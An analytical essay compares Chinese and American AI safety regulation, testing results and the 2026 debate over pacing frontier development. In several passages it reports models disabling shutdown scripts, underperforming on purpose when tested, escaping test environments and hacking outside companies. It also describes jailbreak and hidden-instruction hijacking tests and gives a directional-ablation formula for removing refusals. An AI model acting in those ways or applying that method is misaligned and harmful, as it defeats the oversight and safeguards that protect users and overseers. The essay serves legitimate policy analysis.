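The threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower here than in the race models. It includes more than a million deaths or financial losses of more than $100 billion. Nvidia's shareholders lost nearly six times that amount on paper in a single day after DeepSeek released R1, which few people would call a catastrophe. Competition does much of its harm by leading companies to release dangerous systems, so the risks overlap and their percentages can't be added together. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of what experts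 believe, not as measured frequencies.

The survey doesn't show whether China's government makes competition more dangerous. Its definition of competitive dynamics covers both AI developers and "state-like actors", so an expert worried about competition between OpenAI and Google could give the same answer as one worried about competition between the US and Chinese governments.

The experts were more optimistic when they assumed that governments and companies took practical steps to reduce each risk. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. For the other 19, including competitive dynamics, it was between 5% and 10%.

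## Whether state control makes fast development safer

A government with real power over its companies can make a fast-moving industry safer by keeping products off the market until officials approve them, stopping a whole industry, or punishing careless managers. The same power can also do harm. Officials who win promotion through speed may approve risky projects and then hide the accidents. When one ministry picks a design for the whole country, any flaw in it spreads nationwide. And a regulator that answers to the Communist Party may care more about what a chatbot says about politics than about whether people can control it.

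High-speed trains and driver-assistance software spread quickly in China. Both led to deaths, and the government stepped in each time.

### High-speed rail and the Wenzhou collision

By the end of 2010 China had more than 8,000 km of high-speed railway, the longest network in the world, and had built most of it within a few years. The Ministry of Railways planned the lines, ran the trains and supervised its own safety. The Party removed the minister, Liu Zhijun, for corruption in February 2011. His successor cut the top speed from 350 to 300 km/h at the start of July.

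Three weeks later, on 23 July, one high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near the city of Wenzhou. Forty people died and 172 were injured. Government investigators traced the collision to the signalling. Lightning had blown a fuse in a control unit at a nearby station. Railway signals are supposed to turn red when they fail, but this unit kept reporting the empty track it had last recorded, so the signal for the following train stayed green. Lightning had also damaged a track circuit, which made the train in front stop automatically. Its driver needed more than seven minutes to get it moving again, and the following train hit it at about 99 km/h.

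Haste contributed heavily to the failure. The investigators found that a state signalling institute had designed the unit badly, and that the ministry had broken its own rules when it reviewed and approved the unit. Other stations used the same model, so the ministry had spread the flaw well beyond Wenzhou.

The facts came out slowly and partly against the government's wishes. Within a day, workers had broken up and buried part of the wreck beside the track. The ministry said it needed the space for rescue work, but few people believed it. Propaganda officials told newspapers not to look into the cause. But passengers had been posting about the crash on Weibo, a Chinese social network, almost from the moment it happened, and public anger grew too large to ignore. Premier Wen Jiabao visited the site five days later and promised an open investigation. The investigation's report, due in September,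 came out at the end of December. It was blunt and held 54 officials responsible.

The government fixed the railway much faster than it explained the crash. In August 2011 it lowered speeds again, stopped approving new lines for a while and ordered safety checks. A manufacturer recalled 54 trains from the new Beijing–Shanghai line. In 2013 the government abolished the ministry and made separate bodies responsible for running trains and regulating them. By the end of 2025 the network was about six times as long as it had been in 2010, and there had not been another crash on that scale.

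The conflict of interest carries over to AI, at least in part, because the economic planners who want AI to raise growth also help write its rules. But the facts about an AI failure probably wouldn't come out the same way. Hundreds of people with phones saw the Wenzhou crash. If an AI agent deceived its testers or copied itself out of a company's data centre, the only witnesses might be a few employees with reasons to keep quiet. Engineers in 2011 also knew exactly what a safe signal should have done, while nobody has an equally clear test of whether an AI system will stay under control.

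### Driver assistance after the Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, three university students died on an expressway in Anhui province in an SU7, an electric car made by the phone company Xiaomi. The car was steering itself at 116 km/h while the driver was supposed to watch the road. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to data Xiaomi published, the system warned of an obstacle, the driver took over a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning. At that speed a car covers 32 metres a second, so the barrier was at most about 130 metres away when the warning came. A driver who takes a second to react and then brakes hard needs about 100 metres to stop.

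The role of haste is harder to judge here than at Wenzhou. Chinese carmakers were in a price war and using driver assistance to stand out. A month before the crash, BYD, the largest maker of electric cars, had promised it on nearly all its models, including very cheap ones. Companies advertised it as "smart driving", and some recruited owners to test unfinished software on public roads. The standard SU7 had no lidar, a laser sensor that more expensive versions used to detect obstacles. All this made such a crash more likely. But the system had earlier warned the driver to keep their hands on the wheel, and a careful driver might have avoided the accident with the same software.

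Relatives of the victims wrote about the crash online, and Xiaomi published its timeline on 1 April, three days after the crash. That was much faster than at Wenzhou, but the public still had to rely on an account from Xiaomi, the company with the most to lose.

On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, the industry ministry called in representatives of about 60 companies and told them to stop exaggerating what their systems could do, stop testing unfinished features on customers, and get approval for software updates. It had issued rules on such updates a month before the crash. In September 2025 it published a draft of a mandatory safety standard for driver assistance, with a planned start in January 2027, 21 months after the crash. The same month Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 cars, which it could repair with a software download. In December the ministry approved the first two models that can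 drive themselves under limited conditions, so the crackdown had changed the technology's direction without stopping it.

This case is closer to frontier AI than the railway is. Private companies made the product while competing hard, and much of the danger came from customers trusting the software too much. But the government had tools that it lacks for some AI models. A carmaker knows where its cars are, can update all of them, and needs a licence for each car model before selling it.

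Both times, the government acted decisively only after people had died. That approach works for products whose first serious accident is small, but most fears about frontier models concern accidents that may be too large to learn from.

### What companies have to test before a release

Before offering AI such as a chatbot to the public, a company in China must test it against a national standard and file the results with the internet regulator, which can make the company wait or fix problems. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, the version of the standard that took effect in November 2025 requires developers to guard against 31 risks and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least once a month. Developers must also filter their training data and follow rules for labelling it.

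The standard builds on the regulator's 2024 technical requirements, which set the pass marks. At least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

Tests like these catch common faults more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 requests. A test of 2,000 questions would have about an 18% chance of revealing the fault, or 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous responses daily. A failure rate of one in ten on sensitive questions may be tolerable in an ordinary chatbot, but not in a model that can help someone make a biological weapon.

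Political content comes first on the list of risks, including "undermining national unity and social stability" and other violations of what the Party calls core socialist values. Sample questions co-written by a body that helped draft the standard treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. When the China Media Project asked three approved Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities.

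Any country would test for some of the 31 risks, so not all of the system is censorship. But the effort clearly follows the regulator's priorities. NIST reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot can evidently control a model's answers when the regulator insists.

The larger gap is that the rules exempt companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a model far stronger than anything it has released and let it write code and run experiments, without filing anything. MiniMax uses AI internally in this way to write most of its own code. If recursive self-improvement ever gets out of control, it will probably happen inside a company, before there is a public product to test.

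American rules are patchy too, but one of them covers models used only inside companies. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, notes that California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026 with penalties of up to $1 million. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and tell the state how they assess the risks from models they use only internally. The law doesn't make them wait for approval, so China's checks on chatbots before launch are stricter, although American research models get slightly more scrutiny while they are still internal.

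### The safety framework and loss of control

China's clearest statement on loss of control is a non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the internet regulator, has published a version each September since 2024. Version 2.0, from 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. It also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Officials are to choose the level based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the framework might preview technical standards and possibly regulation.

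The committee released its successor on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about models that misbehave. It warns that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box describes cases reported by the industry, in which some models disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others did worse on purpose once they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. The preface says that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction go beyond what they can predict and control.

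An American safety researcher would recognise all of this. TC260 also calls for officials to act promptly against risks to human survival and for work towards shared rules on catastrophic risks. It includes a risk management framework for agents and safety guidelines for the research stage, which the filing rules don't cover. But it calls AI development the "first priority", and it lists foreign export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips, as a safety risk.

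People disagree about how much such documents matter. In an interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators can use the framework as a yardstick for companies even though it isn't law, and he thought companies would win users' trust by following it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as the internet regulator's way of keeping its influence, since it was in no hurry to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI. A Chinese company has better reasons than most to follow official advice, because the same regulator decides whether it can launch its next product. But it can still ignore any part of the framework that officials don't ask about.

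China's leaders have started to use the same language. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should improve their safeguards against loss of control. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* found no earlier case of Xi mentioning this risk for AI specifically, and doubted that China's leaders were worried about AI with aims of its own. In Chinese policy, keeping AI "controllable" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a state-affiliated think tank, which acknowledged that artificial general intelligence might escape control but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The Qiushi article of November 2026 expresses more alarm, so opinion inside the system may be changing.

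### Binding rules made in 2026

The rules that the government enforced in 2026 were mostly about the content people see and the chatbots they talk to. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified, driven by the requirement to label content made by AI. According to Mills, the regulator punished apps including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Both belong to ByteDance, so the regulator was willing to punish one of the country's largest AI companies. The government also banned AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The July measures on ethics, agents and human-like AI added more detailed duties. The Cybersecurity Law, whose revision took effect in January, now has an article on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China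 #23* found that the article gives developers no new binding obligations.

Few governments can warn as many people about prompt injection as quickly as China's can. In early 2026 many Chinese people installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that operates a user's computer. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned in March that web pages could contain hidden instructions that would make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published advice titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and posts about it got more than a million views on one social network.

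Standards for agents will take longer. TC260 has proposed eight and wants to finish six within one or two years. The report behind them is mostly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and faults that spread between systems. It also mentions limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

China is preparing more rules. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a state-led project was building a common safety test for large models, with data leaks and false answers among its concerns. In November, officials announced standards that would cover AI systems from development to deployment, though AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable. These standards could eventually close the gap for unreleased models. None of the current measures described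 here requires a company to stop training a model once it reaches a dangerous level of ability.

The US government has a clearer record than China's of halting a frontier model. In June 2026, within days of the public release of Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to suspend the model on national security grounds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. China's government has at least as much power to stop a release, but it let developers release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 with their weights.

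### How Chinese and American companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most systematic comparison of companies' safety practices. For the edition of July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using American school grades from A+ to F. The grades for the American and Chinese companies were as follows:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
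|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F |

The average score is 1.78 for the five American companies and 0.74 for the three Chinese ones, roughly a C- against a D-. Unlike the three Chinese companies, all five American companies have published a safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Scores also vary widely within each country, enough that xAI scored lower overall than Zhipu and Alibaba.

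Zhipu and Alibaba come closest to the leading American companies on current harms, where both beat Meta. They fail on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, and on planning for existential risk. One would expect this if the companies mainly do what the regulator asks. The reviewers similarly wrote that the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflect the country's regulation rather than any leadership of their own, and called deferring to the government on existential risk "complete passivity".

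The index probably makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. It depends largely on what companies publish, so a company that gives its test results only to a regulator gets less credit. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's questionnaire, but neither did xAI or the French company Mistral. The evidence also stops in early June. Since then, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* has reported a new safety department at ByteDance and work at DeepSeek against agents that cheat on their tasks. But neither the institute nor a foreign government can give credit for tests that nobody outside has seen.

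American companies have weakened their safety promises under competition. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is a good argument for state control, because a company that falls behind a rival can't rewrite a law the way it can rewrite a voluntary promise. China has the means to impose such a law but so far hasn't done so.

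### What tests of Chinese models found

In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the hidden instructions.

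These figures are partly unfair to DeepSeek. As TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, CAISI ran downloaded copies of the company's models, so the tests missed any filters on its website. But the figures do apply to anyone who installs a downloaded copy. After the rush to install DeepSeek's models in early 2025, a weakness in one of them could appear in thousands of public offices at once, much as the faulty signalling unit did at station after station.

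Later Chinese models have improved unevenly. In 2026 NIST reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. It still blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop working software attacks. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 showed the same lack of resistance to cyberattack work. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that a security company had found that K3 got out of a British test environment, but models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done similar things.

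Missing safeguards matter less when a model is weak at hacking. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32% overall, compared with an average of 76% for the best American models. This made K3 relatively harmless for the time being, but its developer was working hard to make the next model better.

Chinese testers have found many of the same faults in Chinese models that American testers did, which makes American bias a less likely explanation for the results. The think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority also tested coding models and concluded that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, Concordia AI reports. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, found high risks in Chinese models but did not name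 most of them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The government presumably learns which companies did badly, while customers, rival developers and foreigners don't. Withholding the names is a mild form of the secrecy seen after Wenzhou, and it removes one of the easiest ways to make companies improve.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, is the best-known independent observer inside China. It published its latest *State of AI Safety in China* in July 2026 and runs a platform that tests frontier models for risk. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. The uneven progress fits a regulatory system built around services offered to the public, because misuse shows up in a chatbot's answers, where regulators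 look.

Near misses are another source of information. Airlines report them so that others can learn from them before anyone dies. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined how ready 24 countries were to manage frontier AI. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, which suggests that few governments would hear about an AI near miss. The study avoids ranking countries, so it doesn't show whether China does better or worse than the United States.

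### Why nobody can recall open weights

Suppose a company discovers a month after launch that its model helps people make a nerve agent. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can block the requests, replace the model or switch it off. If it has published the weights, thousands of people already have the file and can easily copy it. The company can release a safer version but can't make anyone use it. TC260 lists this as a weakness of open models, along with the ease of removing their safeguards.

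Removing the safeguards takes surprisingly little skill. One method starts by running the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and recording its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *r* that is associated with refusing. If *a* is the model's activity at some moment and *r* has length 1, one then replaces *a* with

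*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *r*)*r*

Directional ablation subtracts the part of a model's internal activity that points towards refusal and leaves the rest alone, without retraining the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did this to 13 open models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), and the models mostly stopped refusing. Users of open-weight models can therefore undo the safety training that companies do and regulators test.

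Leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects better, because the model then doesn't contain that material for users to extract. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, K3, had scored 33%, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement. General programming skill is apparently enough for a lot of hacking. Someone with the weights and enough chips could also train the model on the missing material.

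Another option is to delay releasing a model's weights. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights only later, which gave defenders some time to prepare. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it couldn't control how people changed the model once the weights were public. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after American models had refused to help. Because nobody can withdraw an open model, attackers keep access to it, and so do the people they target, even if a distant company would rather cut them off.

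The Chinese government could stop these releases. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, considers why it hasn't. Open models bring China admiration, foreign users and perhaps customers for its cloud companies, and they undercut expensive American models. Webster doubts the common prediction that the Party will end the releases for fear that dissidents will use the models. Running the best ones at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars, and the government already watches the platforms a dissident would need to reach people. He thinks cyberattacks against Chinese interests are a more likely reason for the government to restrict open models.

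In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported warnings that tighter rules might be imminent as Chinese models approached the frontier. The draft export controls in October were milder than those warnings suggested, because they exempted published models. Concordia AI told its readers that the draft did not mean the end of open weights.

If a serious cyberattack changes Beijing's mind, the government will probably act quickly, as it did with trains and cars. It could forbid the next release within days, but the attackers would still have the weights they used.

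## Whether the United States could slow down without being overtaken

Many Americans who think a slower pace would make AI safer still oppose slowing down, because they expect China to use the time to get ahead. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Chinese companies are only a few months behind.
2. They would not slow down as well.
3. Being overtaken would be worse than the added risk of going fast.
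4. A follower can pass the leader, not merely catch up.

There is good evidence that China is only months behind the United States, although estimates range from two months to eight. The other premises of the argument against slowing down are less certain. People who say that China leaves the United States no choice seldom explain why Chinese companies would advance just as fast with nobody ahead of them.

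### How long a lead lasts

Suppose American companies are seven months ahead, which was Epoch's average for 2023 to 2025, and produce two generations of models a year. If they wait three months before each generation, they lose six months of work a year. If Chinese companies keep up their previous pace, the lead shrinks by six months a year and is gone in about 14 months.

More generally, let 1 be the pace at which both countries advanced before the slowdown. If the Americans slow to a pace *a* and the Chinese advance at a pace *c*, a lead of *L* months lasts

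*T* = *L* / (*c* − *a*)

months. In the example, *L* is 7, *c* is 1 and *a* is 0.5. If *c* is no greater than *a*, the lead never runs out.

In the example, companies spend only three months working on each generation. If they spent the usual six months and added a three-month wait, they would lose three months in every nine, and the lead would last 21 months.

Other assumptions change the answer even more. In the table below, American companies work at half their old pace throughout, and the figures for China's pace are invented.

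| Assumption | China's pace | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 100% | 14 months |
| The lead is only 2 months | 100% | 4 months |
| The lead is 12 months | 100% | 24 months |
| China speeds up in response | 120% | 10 months |
| Chinese companies run short of chips | 80% | 23 months |
| Half of China's progress depends on American progress | 75% | 28 months |
| Chinese companies are short of chips and dependent | 60% | 70 months |

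The 75% figure assumes that half of China's progress continues at full speed while the other half slows along with American progress. If a chip shortage cuts the remaining pace by a fifth, the figure falls to 60% and the American lead lasts almost six years. The claim that America can't slow down therefore depends on China's pace, which nobody has measured without an American leader for China to follow.

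### Catching up without passing

Dependence on American work wouldn't hold Chinese companies back at first. A company seven months behind would still have seven months of American models and methods to learn from, even if the Americans stopped tomorrow. The dependence would start to slow it as it got close. If all its progress came from following American work, the lag would shrink to the time it takes to copy a new model and then stay there. The shortest lag in Epoch's data, four months, is compatible with such a limit but doesn't show that one exists.

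The essay *America First* suggests that if most of what non-American companies release derives from the public abilities of American models, American companies could slow down together and keep their lead without any agreement with China. They could also slow their public releases more than their internal work, which would leave less for others to copy. The essay calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much each foreign release depends on American models. The setback for Chinese labs in autumn 2026 is some evidence of dependence, but it isn't conclusive.

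Some evidence suggests that Chinese AI companies could advance without American ones to follow. Moonshot designs its own architectures, and Chinese companies publish enough that they could learn from each other if American companies stopped publishing. China has overtaken earlier leaders in electric cars and facial recognition, but those industries didn't depend on an input that a rival government could withhold. A chip shortage should also hurt a company more once it leads, because it then has to run the failed experiments itself. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

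American companies could also speed up again. If they worked at half pace until their lead fell from seven months to three and then returned to full speed, they would have eight slower months and still be ahead. But it would be hard to tell when the lead had fallen to three months. If a Chinese company had an unreleased model two months ahead of its best public one, the true lead would be one month when outsiders measured three. It would therefore be sensible for American companies to return to full speed well before the measured lead ran out.

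### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

The proposals became serious because of events inside American companies, listed in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face.

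A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by SmarterX, an AI education company. The number of signatures grew from 1,134 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) to more than 1,200 (Fortune, 2026) and then more than 1,300 (SmarterX). Signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. On the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

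The letter's signers wanted the means to slow down but were not yet asking anyone to do so. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's endorsement, which placed the need "at some point in the future". The letter was easy to sign because it required nothing of the companies at the time.

In September Amodei went further and asked for a slower pace now. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet. When asked how the extra time would be used, he said researchers can learn what goes wrong by studying current models, which are capable enough for this, unlike those of 2023.

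He thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But Bauschard points to the same essay's condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. A seven-month lead is too short for a delay of a year or two. Either the lead has to grow to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, or China has to slow down as well, and Amodei asks for both.

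### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and powers to pace the frontier. Amodei again rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

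This is much milder than the three-month wait in the worked example. Companies would continue training and research with their older models and lose only the extra help from the newest one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Giving up all that help would therefore cut the company's pace roughly in half, and giving up only the newest model's help for two or three months should slow it much less.

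Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the cost with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

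These are medians from very wide distributions, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement. Even so, that wait would use up less than a third of a seven-month lead before AI took over AI research, and at most about 70% before AI could do most office work. If the estimates are roughly right, the lead really is seven months, and China doesn't speed up, the United States could adopt Amodei's wait by itself and still be ahead at both points. If the lead is two months, almost none of it would be left when AI took over AI research.

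Lifland thinks a wait of this length is too short to make AI safe. He expects that to take many years, far longer than any American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show Beijing that Washington is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

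Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait of its own, although its chief executive recommends at least 60. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. In Lifland's model, this delayed dangerous abilities by only two or three days because the company's research continued, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

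### The replies in Washington

Trump answered Amodei's September essay the next day. He said that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen, and that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He didn't rule out guardrails but didn't name any. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act immediately to slow AI development.

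Someone who hates the idea of a Chinese lead can still favour a slowdown if it makes AI a good deal safer. The choice depends on how much a slowdown reduces the risk of catastrophe, and on whether being overtaken is really the worst outcome, as Trump's slogan implies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a slowdown lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 6% and raises the chance of being overtaken by 20 percentage points. Slowing down is then better unless being overtaken is at least a fifth as bad as the catastrophe. If the slowdown lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one point, racing is worthwhile even if being overtaken is just a twentieth as bad.

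In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. He writes that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that if they got through safely, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard replies that drones need factories, minerals and trained soldiers as well as a good model. He also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape control while assuming that it would obey Beijing. His point about drones is good, although China has plenty of factories. The charge of contradiction isn't quite fair, since Amodei's first reason is that China's AI might not obey. It works better against Trump's slogan, because a country doesn't win by building an AI it can't control.

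David Sacks, the Trump adviser, objected to the proposals on other grounds. In September he said that companies were welcome to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return, and that product liability, not government approval, should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Three days later he described the alarm as a political ploy. He suggested that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had gone public with his fears, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). After the November plan, Sacks spoke of "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported the charge, along with pleas for strict limits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google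 DeepMind made on a single day.

People outside the political right are also suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the company that is winning to set the pace. Audits and licences do tend to favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. The waiting period is a poor example of regulatory capture, though, because it would most hurt the company with the best new model. Under liability law, a court can make a company pay for a faulty product, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks for regulation in addition to liability and says that following the new rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

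The administration's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on 29 September to four layers of oversight. These include internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and internal controls, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no binding rules, as Kanchwala explains in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, although the White House was considering giving it legal force.

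Outside audits could still prepare the way for a slowdown, because a government can't enforce a waiting period unless someone inside the companies can see which models the companies are using. In 2027, Congress may be more willing to require a waiting period. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Democrats take control of both houses in January, though Trump could veto what they pass.

### How the debate looks from China

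The Chinese experts whom Global Times interviewed in September think the American factions want the same thing. In Sputnik's republished version, *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says that officials openly want to preserve American dominance, while companies talk about slowing down because they want to stop competitors from closing the gap. He predicts that no company will actually slow down: "They all want others to slow down while ..." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, calls the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments haven't given them an overwhelming lead. Fudan University researchers in Shanghai similarly ask which commercial and political interests shape Anthropic's policies.

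Those who suspect a plot to contain China have a point. Amodei's essay combines a slower American pace with tighter chip controls and action against distillation, so China would have to accept a larger disadvantage while the United States slowed down. Mowshowitz reports that the November essay answers worries about China partly by supporting three bills on export controls. Anthropic's delay, which Lifland estimates at two or three days, is also close to what Ma predicted. But such a plot doesn't explain why more than a thousand employees of AI companies, many of whom hold shares in them, asked for tools that would limit their own work. Coxon wanted Washington and Beijing to slow down together.

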